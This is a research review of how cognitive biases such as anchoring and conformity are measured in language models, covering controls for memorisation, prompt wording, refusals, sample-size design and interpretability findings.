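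A test of recall needs a control. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to pick the original version of a description from four similar texts. It favoured the original for 47.2% of 200 published descriptions, compared with 25% expected by chance, and did exactly as well on unpublished descriptions. Something other than memorisation, perhaps the originals' more natural phrasing, must have led it to choose them.

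Models often recognise social experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, gave six recent models each study's instructions and asked them to infer its aim. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot review of 39 papers. The pilot used a different set of studies, so the increase may not be due entirely to better models. At least half of the models recognised the aim in 84% of the conformity studies, but in only 36% of the studies of cognitive bias in social settings.

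A model may recognise an experiment when asked without that recognition affecting its answers. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 258 experiments, mostly on everyday reasoning. Given only the materials, the best model could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments. The models did not match human answers significantly better on experiments whose titles they came closer to naming. This is somewhat reassuring about lesser-known experiments, but a model could know how a conformity experiment is supposed to turn out without knowing any paper's title.

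Psychologists similarly worry that human participants may guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it. This worry may be exaggerated for some kinds of study. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling more than 12,000 participants the hypothesis did not change the effects. Bose's results show that this reassurance doesn't extend to language models.

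### Label, content and persona

Bose varied the prompt, the content and the model's persona. A labelled prompt identified the task as, for example, a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while an unlabelled prompt presented the same task as routine work. The content was either the textbook version or an invented version with the same structure. For example, strings of symbols replaced the lines that Asch's participants had compared, and made-up commodities replaced real quantities. The model had no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions for each experiment. The published data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments.

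In their purest forms, the three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Textbook, unlabelled | Textbook, labelled | Invented, unlabelled | Invented, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of published answers | Effect | Effect | None | None |
| Script triggered by the label | None | Effect | None | Effect |
| Unprompted disposition | Effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |

No single explanation fitted all the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Conformity and framing effects appeared only with a label, while anchoring appeared only with invented quantities, with or without a label. Bose had planned to give each experiment a single replication score but dropped the idea because the score hid these differences.

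The label contrast shows whether an effect depends on naming the experiment, but not why. The model may recognise the experiment and reproduce its known result, or it may treat the word "conformity" as an instruction to conform. A researcher could help distinguish these explanations by mislabelling the experiment, for example by telling the model that the line-matching task is a study of anchoring. If the model conformed as often as it did with the correct label, the word "conformity" could not be the cause, though any mention of a psychology experiment might be. If it stopped conforming, the content of the label would matter. Bose's software can run this test, but Bose has not yet done so.

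Invented content rules out word-for-word recall, but not knowledge of the experiment's structure. A model may have learned that people avoid risk when a choice is framed as a gain, and apply this to a story it has never seen. An effect in the unlabelled, invented condition could therefore still come from a script, if the story's structure is enough to trigger it. For knowledge tests, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) similarly distinguishes verbatim memory, which paraphrasing a question deals with, from more diffuse memory, which requires new material to detect. Invented tasks can also be harder than the originals. On the symbol task, Llama models made errors in up to 10% of trials even without group pressure.

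The persona contrast is the hardest to interpret. The disagreeable persona was "comfortable disagreeing with others", which amounts to an instruction not to conform. In the experiment on returning favours, the persona alone determined whether the model complied with a peer's request, so the favour could not have an effect. Without a persona, the favour made compliance 1.23 times as likely in the labelled textbook condition and 0.77 times as likely in the unlabelled invented one. The experiment therefore gives no stable estimate of reciprocity.

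Only the conformity experiment used more than one model. Each experiment had one textbook scenario and one invented one, so a difference between them might come from peculiarities of those two stories. Bose ran every trial at a temperature of 0.7. The study shows that labels and content can greatly change a bias score, but not how often they do so in other models.

### Refusals as missing data

In a minimal-group experiment, people join groups on a trivial basis, such as preferring Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's, and then divide points between the groups. They tend to favour their own group. When Bose gave gpt-oss-120B this task, it often declined to divide the points. The table shows how often it refused.

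| Content | Label | Agreeable persona | No persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Unlabelled | 0.0% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Textbook | Labelled | 2.5% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Invented | Unlabelled | 1.9% | 19.4% | 4.4% |
| Invented | Labelled | 3.8% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Refusals would do little harm if they were equally common in every condition and unrelated to the answers the model would otherwise have given. But without a persona, labelling the experiment made refusals more common for the painters' groups and less common for groups assigned by a fictional coin flip. Bose suggests that in the fictional case, the label made it clearer that nobody would suffer discrimination.

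We can calculate how much the missing answers could change the average favouritism score. The score is the points given to the model's own group minus those given to the other group, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the labelled textbook condition, Bose reports scores of 0.215 to 0.248 among the remaining answers, for the model with no persona and with the agreeable one. With no persona, 23.8% of the answers are missing. If every refusal had instead been an answer scoring 1, the average could be as high as 0.762 × 0.248 + 0.238 = 0.43. If each had scored −1, it could be as low as 0.762 × 0.215 − 0.238 = −0.07. So we can't be sure that the model would favour its own group at all. With the agreeable persona, only 2.5% of the answers are missing, and the same calculation gives a range of 0.18 to 0.27.

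These are worst cases, and the truth probably lies well inside them. A researcher should still report refusals separately for every condition and check whether the conclusion holds at these bounds. Refusals are easy to overlook. Bose's program at first recorded them as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes and the program searched for straight ones.

### When the wording matters more than the sample

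Running the same prompt thousands of times can make the statistical uncertainty in a model's average answer very small, but it won't reveal whether that prompt has an unusual effect. Physicists call the resulting error systematic. Seryakov, a former particle physicist who studies AI behaviour, points out that there is no general mathematical recipe for estimating it, and that researchers have to know how their own experiment could mislead them.

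In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, published in *Electronics*, Pagliaro (2026) measured both kinds of uncertainty for eleven biases in eight models. According to Bose's summary, the uncertainty from prompt wording was larger than the statistical uncertainty for most biases. Many effects were significant in an analysis of individual trials but not in a more conservative test that compared wordings.

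A made-up example shows how this can happen. Five wordings of a test produce effects of 25, 20, 2, −5 and 3 percentage points, for an average of 9. Each result comes from 200 pairs of control and treatment answers. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 70 points, the standard error across all 1,000 pairs is 70/√1,000, or 2.2 points, and the average of 9 is highly significant. But if each wording counts as one observation, the standard error is 5.7 points, and the average is not significantly different from zero.

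Both analyses are correct, but they support different claims. The first shows that these five prompts, taken together, shift the model's answers (claim 1). The second tests whether other wordings would do the same (claim 2).

Some apparent wording effects are just noise, however, so attributing every change to wording exaggerates its importance. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), a study of social stereotypes, asked eight models about 200 statements using five equivalent questions. A model's choice changed at least once for 17.1% of the combinations of model and statement. In sets of three requests, the choice changed in 10.5% of cases when the wordings differed and in 6.3% when they were identical, even though the temperature was 0.

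### Prompt detail and model size

In *The Bias is in the Details*, the largest study of how prompts affect bias scores, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) wrote 220 scenario templates for eight biases and filled each with 25 sets of details, such as different trades and tools. They wrote every scenario at five levels of prompt detail and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The simplest prompts gave little beyond the question. More detailed prompts added a clear statement of the task, a list of steps and a description of a good answer, and the most detailed also added true background information.

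More detail usually reduced the share of biased answers, but not always. Higher scores in this table mean fewer biased answers.

| Level of detail | Anchoring | Framing | Availability | Overattribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.509 | 0.821 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.561 | 0.868 | 0.523 |
| 4 | 0.621 | 0.538 | 0.871 | 0.547 |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.549 | 0.866 | 0.539 |

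Availability bias means judging something likely because an example comes easily to mind, and overattribution means explaining behaviour by someone's character rather than their situation. With the simplest prompts, the models were only slightly more prone to overattribution than to availability bias (0.667 against 0.722). With the most detailed prompts, the gap was about six times as wide (0.539 against 0.866). Some of the detailed prompts also asked for "objective", "accurate" or "fair" answers, so an improvement with those prompts may show that the model follows instructions, not that it needed more information.

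Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, with smaller gains above about 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average score rose from 0.427 for the smallest model to 0.694 for the 32-billion-parameter model, and the 72-billion-parameter model also scored 0.694. The paper's often-quoted figure of 39.5% for the benefit of size is less useful, because the abstract presents it as the share of cases in which bias falls, while the conclusion presents it as the maximum reduction in bias.

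Knipper and colleagues calculate each score by subtracting the share of biased answers from 1. They have no control prompt, so the scores don't measure a difference between treatment and control. An answer unrelated to the question therefore counts as resistance to bias. This may be why Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 0.643 on anchoring, while Llama 3.1 with eight billion scored only 0.542. If one of three options is the biased one, a program that guesses at random will score 0.67 on average.

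The effect of model size may also depend on the task. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Averaging both kinds of task into one score would hide these opposite trends.

### How many prompts a claim needs

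Claim 1 needs only the prompts it mentions, with enough answers to each to make the statistical error small. For claim 2, the researcher has to sample stories and wordings as well as answers. Suppose a test uses S stories, W wordings of each story and n pairs of answers per wording. If the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of σ_s, between wordings of a story with σ_w, and between pairs of answers with σ_e, then

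standard error² = σ_s²/S + σ_w²/(S × W) + σ_e²/(S × W × n)

The next table assumes that σ_s and σ_w are both 10 percentage points and σ_e is 70. Every design uses 1,000 pairs of answers.

| Stories | Wordings per story | Pairs per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 14.3 points |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 10.5 points |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 3.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 2.4 points |

Rewording a single story helps a little, but writing new stories helps much more because each one also has new wording. The researcher still needs several wordings of at least some stories to find out whether results vary more with the story or with the wording.

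The number of stories needed varies from test to test. A test has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Under the assumptions above, detecting a 10-point effect would require about 26 stories with 1,000 pairs of answers in total, and about 16 even with unlimited answers. A 5-point effect would require more than 60 stories. A pilot study can provide realistic values for the three standard deviations.

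Gan and colleagues show with real answers that varying the prompts gives more accurate scores. They used 72,000 combinations of prompts and statements to calculate a reference score for each model, then estimated it from samples of 200 answers. Samples that used a single prompt template missed the reference by 10.6 percentage points on average, while random samples from the whole set missed it by 1.9. The single-template samples also put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for the random samples.

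The benchmark of Malberg and colleagues tests each bias in 200 settings, but all the tests of a given bias follow the same basic design. The benchmark therefore provides much better evidence that an effect holds across settings than that it holds across ways of testing it.

The order of the answer options can strongly affect a model's choices. In the recall test in *Seeing Is Locating*, GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97% of its answers, so the paper placed the original text in each of the four positions and averaged the results. A test with two options needs both orders. With k unordered options, k rotations are enough to put every option in every position once. Malberg and colleagues instead reversed a random half of the items, which balances the average over a large test but not the score on any one item.

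### When no effect appears

A sunk cost is past spending that cannot be recovered. It should not affect the decision to continue a project, but people often continue failing projects because they have already spent money on them. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B whether to continue a failing project, with or without a sentence about money already invested. The sentence made no difference in nine of the twelve conditions, and in the other three it shifted the share of decisions to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Pagliaro also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models tested.

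Bose's result is hard to explain as the model recalling an answer or following a script triggered by the label, because the effect was just as absent from unlabelled prompts with invented content. But the prompts also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. If this led the model to abandon the project almost every time, there were hardly any decisions left for the sentence about past spending to change. Bose did not give these prompts to people. The human figure comes from earlier studies with other materials, and people who read such plain advice might abandon the project too.

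The test also left out some possible causes of the human effect. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several, including feeling responsible for the original decision and believing that the project is nearly finished. A sentence about past investment does not necessarily create either condition.

The precision of a null result, like that of a positive one, depends on the range of prompts. Bose calculates that an observed rate of zero in 160 answers per condition is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. That margin covers random variation in the answers to these prompts, not variation between stories. In the made-up design with 20 stories and a standard error of 3.9 points, an observed average effect of zero would be compatible with a true effect of up to about 8 points in either direction. The average can also be zero when individual stories shift the answers strongly in opposite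 directions.

A stronger sunk-cost test would use many stories in which the best decision is uncertain, so that the model sometimes chooses to continue even when the prompt mentions no past spending. The researcher would also give the same stories to people. If people showed the usual effect and the model did not, the stories could no longer explain the null result.

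## Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune that the experimenters had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

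Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed an index for comparing such results across questions:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors make no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. If the anchors are 100 and 500 and the median estimates are 220 and 416, the index is 196/400, or 0.49, which Bose uses as the human baseline. The wheel experiment gives 20/55, or 0.36. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

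Jacowitz and Kahneman took their anchors from the estimates of a separate group of people who had seen no anchor, so the anchors were high or low but not absurd. This step can fail with a language model, because if the model gives the same answer every time without an anchor, there is no range of answers from which to choose a high and a low value.

### Four explanations of the human effect

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate too little. Someone who starts at 65% and works down may stop at 45% because it is the first figure that seems plausible, while someone who works up from 10% may stop at 25%.

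Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler instead proposed that anchoring comes from selective retrieval. Someone considering whether the average temperature in Germany is above 20°C may think of summer days, while someone considering 5°C may think of winter. Each then bases an estimate on a one-sided sample of true memories.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested that an anchor changes how people use the response scale. After thinking about an animal that weighs 10 kg, someone may feel that 1,000 kg is too large a number for a giraffe, although their idea of a giraffe has not changed.

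People may also take the number as a hint. Speakers usually have a reason for mentioning a number, so a participant can reasonably suspect that it is close to the answer. This inference is hard to justify when a wheel of fortune picks the number, but many anchoring experiments put the number in a question instead.

These explanations lead to different predictions for a language model.

| Explanation | Prediction for a model |
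|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Written reasoning starts at the anchor and moves away from it, and longer reasoning weakens the effect |
| Selective retrieval | The anchor makes matching facts more likely to appear in the model's output, and asking for reasons against the anchor weakens the effect |
| Changed use of the scale | The effect disappears if the model answers in another form, such as by naming an object of the same weight |
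| Number taken as a hint | A number from a reliable source moves the answer, and a random number does not |

More than one explanation may be right, and psychologists haven't settled how much each contributes. A researcher can still test whether a model shares the human construct by checking whether the same conditions affect anchoring in both. People still anchor when the number is random, when they are paid for accuracy and when they are warned about the effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that anchoring weakens when people think of reasons why the anchor may be wrong. It seems to disappear when they know the exact answer. A model would have to show the same pattern on new questions.

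### Known facts and invented quantities

How much gpt-oss-120B anchors depends heavily on whether it knows the answer. On Bose's general-knowledge questions, its median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six combinations of label and persona. On questions about invented quantities, the index ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. The label, which told the model it was in an anchoring study, made little difference. With no persona, for example, it raised the index on invented quantities from 0.95 to 1.01.

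In 3% to 4% of its answers about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. Bose used medians to keep these answers from distorting the index. The answers suggest that plausibility had some influence on the model's estimates, even for things that don't exist.

Anchors don't shift every model's answers. In a pricing scenario, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an anchoring index of 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5, based on 20 runs of each model under each of two anchoring conditions. The other models tested gave the same answer in every run. With only one scenario, we can't tell whether those models resist anchors in general or just give a fixed answer to that question.

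### Numbers from random sources

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested the hint explanation more directly by attributing the same numbers either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally. For example, if the true value is 60, the anchors are 90 and 40. Estimates of 66 after the high anchor and 54 after the low anchor give an index of ln(66/54)/ln(90/40), or about 0.25.

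With random numbers, the average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.039 for gpt-oss-120B, which agrees with Bose's result for known facts. It was 0.946 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Numbers from an unrelated generator should not affect a model that uses numbers only as hints, so the hint explanation does not fit Qwen3-8B well.

The low scores are harder to interpret, because a low index can reflect an ability to answer the questions unaided as well as good judgement about sources. A model that can already answer a question correctly doesn't need to rely on an anchor, whatever its source. Jhang planned significance tests for GPT-6.1 Sol's anchoring scores but dropped them after a preliminary screening for questions the model could already answer.

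The index also depended on the form of the answer. When Jhang kept the same questions and anchors but asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.338 and gpt-oss-120B's rose to 0.197. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.91 to 0.14.

Other small models also respond to irrelevant numbers. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence containing a slot machine's number before each of 100 factual questions. This number was the anchor, and the control prompts replaced it with a string of Xs. The models chose from nine answers spanning the range between the low and high anchors, and the researchers calculated each model's average answer from the probabilities it gave them. Low anchors reduced this average and high anchors raised it in all four models. Together the two shifts covered about 25% of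 the range for Qwen2.5-7B and 34% for its instruction-tuned version, but only 8% and 9% for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A shift of 25% is roughly comparable to an anchoring index of 0.25.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also measured probabilities instead of sampled answers. For six open models with up to seven billion parameters, it calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average. The questions resembled the one about African countries but were about other groups, such as Asian or English-speaking countries. Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the typical answer by 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points in the original human experiment. Dividing by the 55 points between the anchors gives 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for people. The human figure comes from a single question, so the comparison shows only that the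 models' shift was in the expected direction and fairly modest.

Presentation matters for images as well. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) measured how embedded numbers from 0 to 10 affected the scores that six models gave to 700 images. The numbers accounted for between 18% and 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. The paper also tested three of the models with four different wordings around the number. All four produced anchoring, but the wording that referred to other people's judgements generally had the weakest effect. The hint explanation doesn't easily account for this, because other people's scores are usually better evidence than an arbitrary number.

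### Does more reasoning help?

Experiments in 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o suggested that anchoring was hard to remove with simple instructions. According to Jhang, the stronger models remained anchored when researchers told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Those models answered directly unless a prompt asked them to reason, so the results don't show whether models trained to reason before answering would also remain anchored.

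Huang and colleagues found lower anchoring scores in two reasoning models than in the conversational models they tested. For each of the 60 questions in their main test, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, then gave an estimate in the same conversation. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. The table shows five of the eleven models.

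| Model | Average index | Questions counted as anchored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7% |

The difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is small, and the models differ in many ways besides whether they reason. There is also a problem with the questions. When Jhang later reused the set, 19 of the 60 turned out to have no factual answer because they concerned matters such as personal preferences, bargaining or pay. In a bargaining question, the number may be relevant information about what the other side expects.

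The two-step format can also turn a response bias into apparent anchoring. Suppose a model answers "higher" whatever the anchor is. It might then give estimates consistent with that answer, such as 600 after an anchor of 500 and 2,600 after one of 2,500. The index would be 1, even if the model's only tendency was to choose the word "higher". Researchers can check for this by putting "lower" before "higher" in half of the prompts, and by comparing the results with prompts that mention a number without asking for a comparison.

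In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) compared reasoning models with closely related models, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The anchoring test used five of the management stories written by Malberg and colleagues. All seven models showed anchoring. The average score was +0.163, a shift of about 16 percentage points on an eleven-option scale from 0% to 100%, in the direction expected of people. No amount of additional reasoning reliably reduced the anchoring.

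The study covered only a limited range of reasoning lengths. Kraishan requested up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, but GPT-5.1 used only about 117 on average whenever reasoning was on. The Claude model's average rose from 0 to 620. DeepSeek-R1 used more than 1,500, but its reasoning could not be switched off, so its results don't show how it would answer without reasoning. These figures still cast doubt on a simple version of the adjustment explanation, in which any extra thought moves the answer further from the anchor.

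Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five stories, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the original effect, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The remedy that works in people is finding reasons against the number, which this experiment did not test.

Reasoning may have seemed more useful in Huang and colleagues' study than in Kraishan's because it can help a model recall or work out a fact, such as the weight of a pelican, while the management stories have no correct answer to find. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Jhang notes that Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, which have no fixed correct price either.

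### Is it a bias to follow the only number available?

Bose points out that when a prompt asks about an invented quantity, the anchor may be the only information about it. Using that information is arguably rational. A standard formula for combining evidence makes the argument more precise. Suppose a respondent has their own estimate of a quantity, with uncertainty σ_k, and treats the anchor as another estimate with a typical error of σ_a. If both errors are normally distributed and independent, the best combined estimate is

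estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own estimate

w = σ_k² / (σ_k² + σ_a²)

Changing the anchor by 100 changes this estimate by 100w, so the anchoring index is w. The next table shows w when the respondent expects the anchor to be off by about 20.

| Respondent's own uncertainty (σ_k) | Rational anchoring index |
|---|---|
| 0 (knows the answer) | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| Extremely large (knows almost nothing) | Nearly 1 |

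A perfectly rational respondent could therefore produce Bose's results of 0 for known facts and about 1 for invented quantities. Even the human average of 0.49 doesn't by itself show irrationality, because it would be the right index for someone who trusted the anchor as much as their own estimate.

The wheel of fortune is a better test because its number contains no information about the United Nations. For anyone who understands this, σ_a is effectively infinite and w should be 0. People still had an index of 0.36. The same argument applies to the slot machine and the random-number generator, so the shifts in Qwen3-8B and the four models that Owusu and colleagues tested are better evidence of bias than the larger shifts in Bose's study.

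Every anchor in Jhang's test was within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so a model that knew nothing about a quantity would have done quite well by copying the anchor. But the model tested had no opportunity to discover this pattern, because each prompt described its number as random and the model answered each one in a separate conversation.

A random anchor can't show whether a model's estimates are biased when the quantity is invented. If a respondent knows nothing about the quantity, copying the number is no less accurate than any other guess. The respondent's mistake, if there is one, would be to become more confident because of the number. To find a bias in the estimates themselves, a researcher needs questions on which following the anchor would make the model's answers less accurate.

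### Questions with graded knowledge

The questions would cover quantities that the model can give exactly, roughly or hardly at all, such as the populations of a capital city, a provincial town and a remote village. The researcher would first ask each question 100 times without an anchor and record the spread of the answers. They would then repeat the questions with high and low anchors, attributing the same numbers to a reliable source in some prompts and to a random number generator in others.

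At least three kinds of respondent could produce Bose's results at the two extremes. They would behave differently in between.

| Respondent | Partly known quantity, reliable number | Partly known quantity, random number |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs evidence rationally | Answers between its own estimate and the anchor | No shift |
| Recalls the answer or copies the number | Some answers near its own estimate, others at the anchor | The same mixture |
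| Has a human-like bias | Answers between its own estimate and the anchor | A shift that should not occur |

The researcher would have to look at individual answers as well as averages. If a model ignores the anchors in half of its answers and copies them in the other half, its average answer gives an index of 0.5, very close to the human figure, even though no single answer is a compromise between knowledge and anchor. Human averages can hide a similar mixture, so the researcher should check the distribution of people's answers too.

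In each row of Huang and colleagues' table above, the average index is close to the proportion of anchored questions, as it would be if the index were 1 on anchored questions and 0 on the others. Many less extreme patterns could also produce these averages, but an average in the human range doesn't establish that a model partly relies on anchors as people do.

The data don't establish Bose's conclusion that gpt-oss-120B, unlike people, does not rely partially on an anchor when its knowledge is partial. Bose did not test questions graded by how much the model knows, so the absence of partial reliance could be due to the choice of questions rather than the model. The results do rule out a constant pull from anchors regardless of what the model knows. People don't seem to have such a pull either, since exact knowledge also protects them.

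Some evidence suggests that a model's certainty affects anchoring more than its accuracy does. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong and followed them when they were accurate but unsure. The formula above predicts this, because w depends on the respondent's own uncertainty, not on whether the answer is correct. The spread of a model's unanchored answers is therefore a better guide to its expected index than the percentage it gets right, although a narrow spread may not capture all of its uncertainty.

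### Evidence from inside the models

To study how an anchor affects a model's answer, Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor. The three parts other than the anchor can each be included or left out, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, Valencia-Clavijo calculated how much adding the anchor changed the logarithm of an answer's probability, then averaged the eight changes. This average is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure originally used to describe voting power.

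The attributions often did not match the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, a higher anchor usually raised the expected answer but reduced the average attribution. The two can differ because the reported attribution is an average over all 101 possible answers. If a high anchor raised the log-probability of every answer above 50% by 1 and lowered that of every answer below 50% by 1, the expected answer would rise but the average attribution would be 0. The average mainly measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, and Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that it reveals the underlying process.

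Owusu and colleagues measured the difference between each model's scores for the correct option and for the option matching the anchor. They then ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated contribution to the change in this difference from the control run to the anchored run. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections as they were in the control run and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. Averaged over different numbers of retained connections, their best method recovered between 92% and 97% of the gap between the two runs.

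Within each model, low and high anchors acted through closely related connections. The important connections were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but in earlier layers of the Llama models. Instruction tuning left the important connections in roughly the same layers but changed which individual ones mattered most. Huang and colleagues, using a different method, found anchoring effects mainly in early layers.

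These experiments are good evidence that the number affects the answer through identifiable parts of the model, which rules out the shift being just noise in the sampled answers. But the number would need some route to the answer whether the model was taking it as a hint, copying it or showing a human-like bias, so finding the route does not show which of these is happening.

A more informative experiment would compare how numbers from reliable and random sources affect the answer inside the model. If the source made no difference to this process, it would be less plausible that the model treats the anchor as a hint. To test selective retrieval, researchers could check whether a high anchor activates facts that support a high answer, and whether blocking those facts removes the anchoring effect. If both were true, that would support the view that models and humans share a process, at the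 level of detail psychologists use to describe it.

### Which claims the anchoring evidence supports

The evidence clearly supports claim 1, that anchoring occurs in particular prompts, for many models. It also supports claim 2, that the effect holds across wordings and content, but only within limits. Anchoring has appeared with factual questions, management stories and image ratings, but it can disappear when a model knows the answer, and some of the strongest current models show little of it on factual questions. Kraishan's result for management decisions comes from only five stories.

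Support for claim 3, a stable difference between models, is weaker. The gap between Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120B is very large when each model gives one estimate, but most of it disappears when each gives five. Some of the remaining gap may be due to a difference in knowledge. To establish a stable difference, a researcher would need to match the questions to what each model knows and then find the same ranking on separate sets of questions.

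None of these studies establishes claim 4, that models have the same construct as people. Models and people both resist anchors when they know the answer, but a rational respondent would too. The more distinctive human result is that people shift partway towards a number they know is random. Owusu and colleagues' averages are compatible with such a shift, but they could also come from a mixture of answers that copy the anchor and answers unaffected by it.

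Claim 5, which forecasts behaviour in use, needs a different kind of study that compares test scores with what the same models do later. The negotiations that Takenami and colleagues simulated are closer to real use than questions about pelicans. But an opening offer contains real information about what a seller wants, so a test that uses reliable numbers may predict a model's bargaining better than one that uses numbers from a wheel of fortune.

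## Conformity

Solomon Asch published the best-known conformity experiment in 1951. Eight people sat in a row and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Seven of them were actors, and on the critical trials they all named the same wrong line before the only real participant spoke. Participants repeated the wrong answer on about a third of these trials. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that 37 other volunteers, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong less than 0.7% of the time. The lines were therefore easy to compare, and the actors' answers caused the errors.

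The figure of about a third is a share of trials, not of people, and some participants never conformed. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of studies that used Asch's task found more conformity in collectivist cultures than in individualist ones, and a decline in the United States since the 1950s. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023), a study of conformity to groups of robots, notes that some replications failed and that Asch's participants were all young white male students.

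### Two reasons to agree with a group

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence. Informational influence occurs when someone follows others because they may know better, as a tourist probably does when joining the longest queue for ice cream. Normative influence occurs when someone follows others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. A guest who praises a bad cake is probably being polite in this way.

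Psychologists have tried to separate the two. People conform more when others can see their answers, as expected if they want to be accepted. If they also conform because others may be right, they should do so more when the question is hard, and Asch found more conformity when the lines were closer in length. Some of his participants explained their errors by doubting their eyesight, so even his easy task may have involved some informational influence.

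When one of the actors gave the correct answer, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%. Having an ally may make disagreeing less awkward, but it also gives the participant evidence that they are right. A dissenter who gives a different wrong answer is a cleaner test, because they break the group's unanimity without supporting the participant's answer. Allen and Levine found in 1969 that an ally who agreed with the participant reduced conformity on every type of question, while a dissenter whose answer was more extreme than the group's reduced it only on some.

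### Four possible causes in a model

At least four things could cause a language model to change its answer after reading other answers, and each requires a different control.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound inference from the peers' answers | Say that the peers are usually right, or that they guessed at random | The model follows reliable peers and ignores random ones |
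| Training to please the user | Let the user favour a different answer from the peers | The model follows the user |
| Repetition of an answer in the prompt | Give the same answers without attributing them to anyone | The effect is just as large without peers |
| Something like a concern for approval | Keep the answers the same, but make the model's vote public or secret | The model follows the peers more when its vote is public |

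The first cause need not be a bias at all. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models played a clinician choosing between two equally likely diagnoses. The patient's symptom indicated the right diagnosis with 66.7% accuracy, which gives odds of 2 to 1. The other clinicians were also right 66.7% of the time, so if their errors are independent, each one who disagrees halves the odds:

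odds that the model's first diagnosis is right = 2 × (1/2)^k

Here k is the number of clinicians who disagree with the model. If one disagrees, the odds that the model is right are even. If three disagree, the odds fall to 1 to 4, which means the group will be right 80% of the time, so the model should switch.

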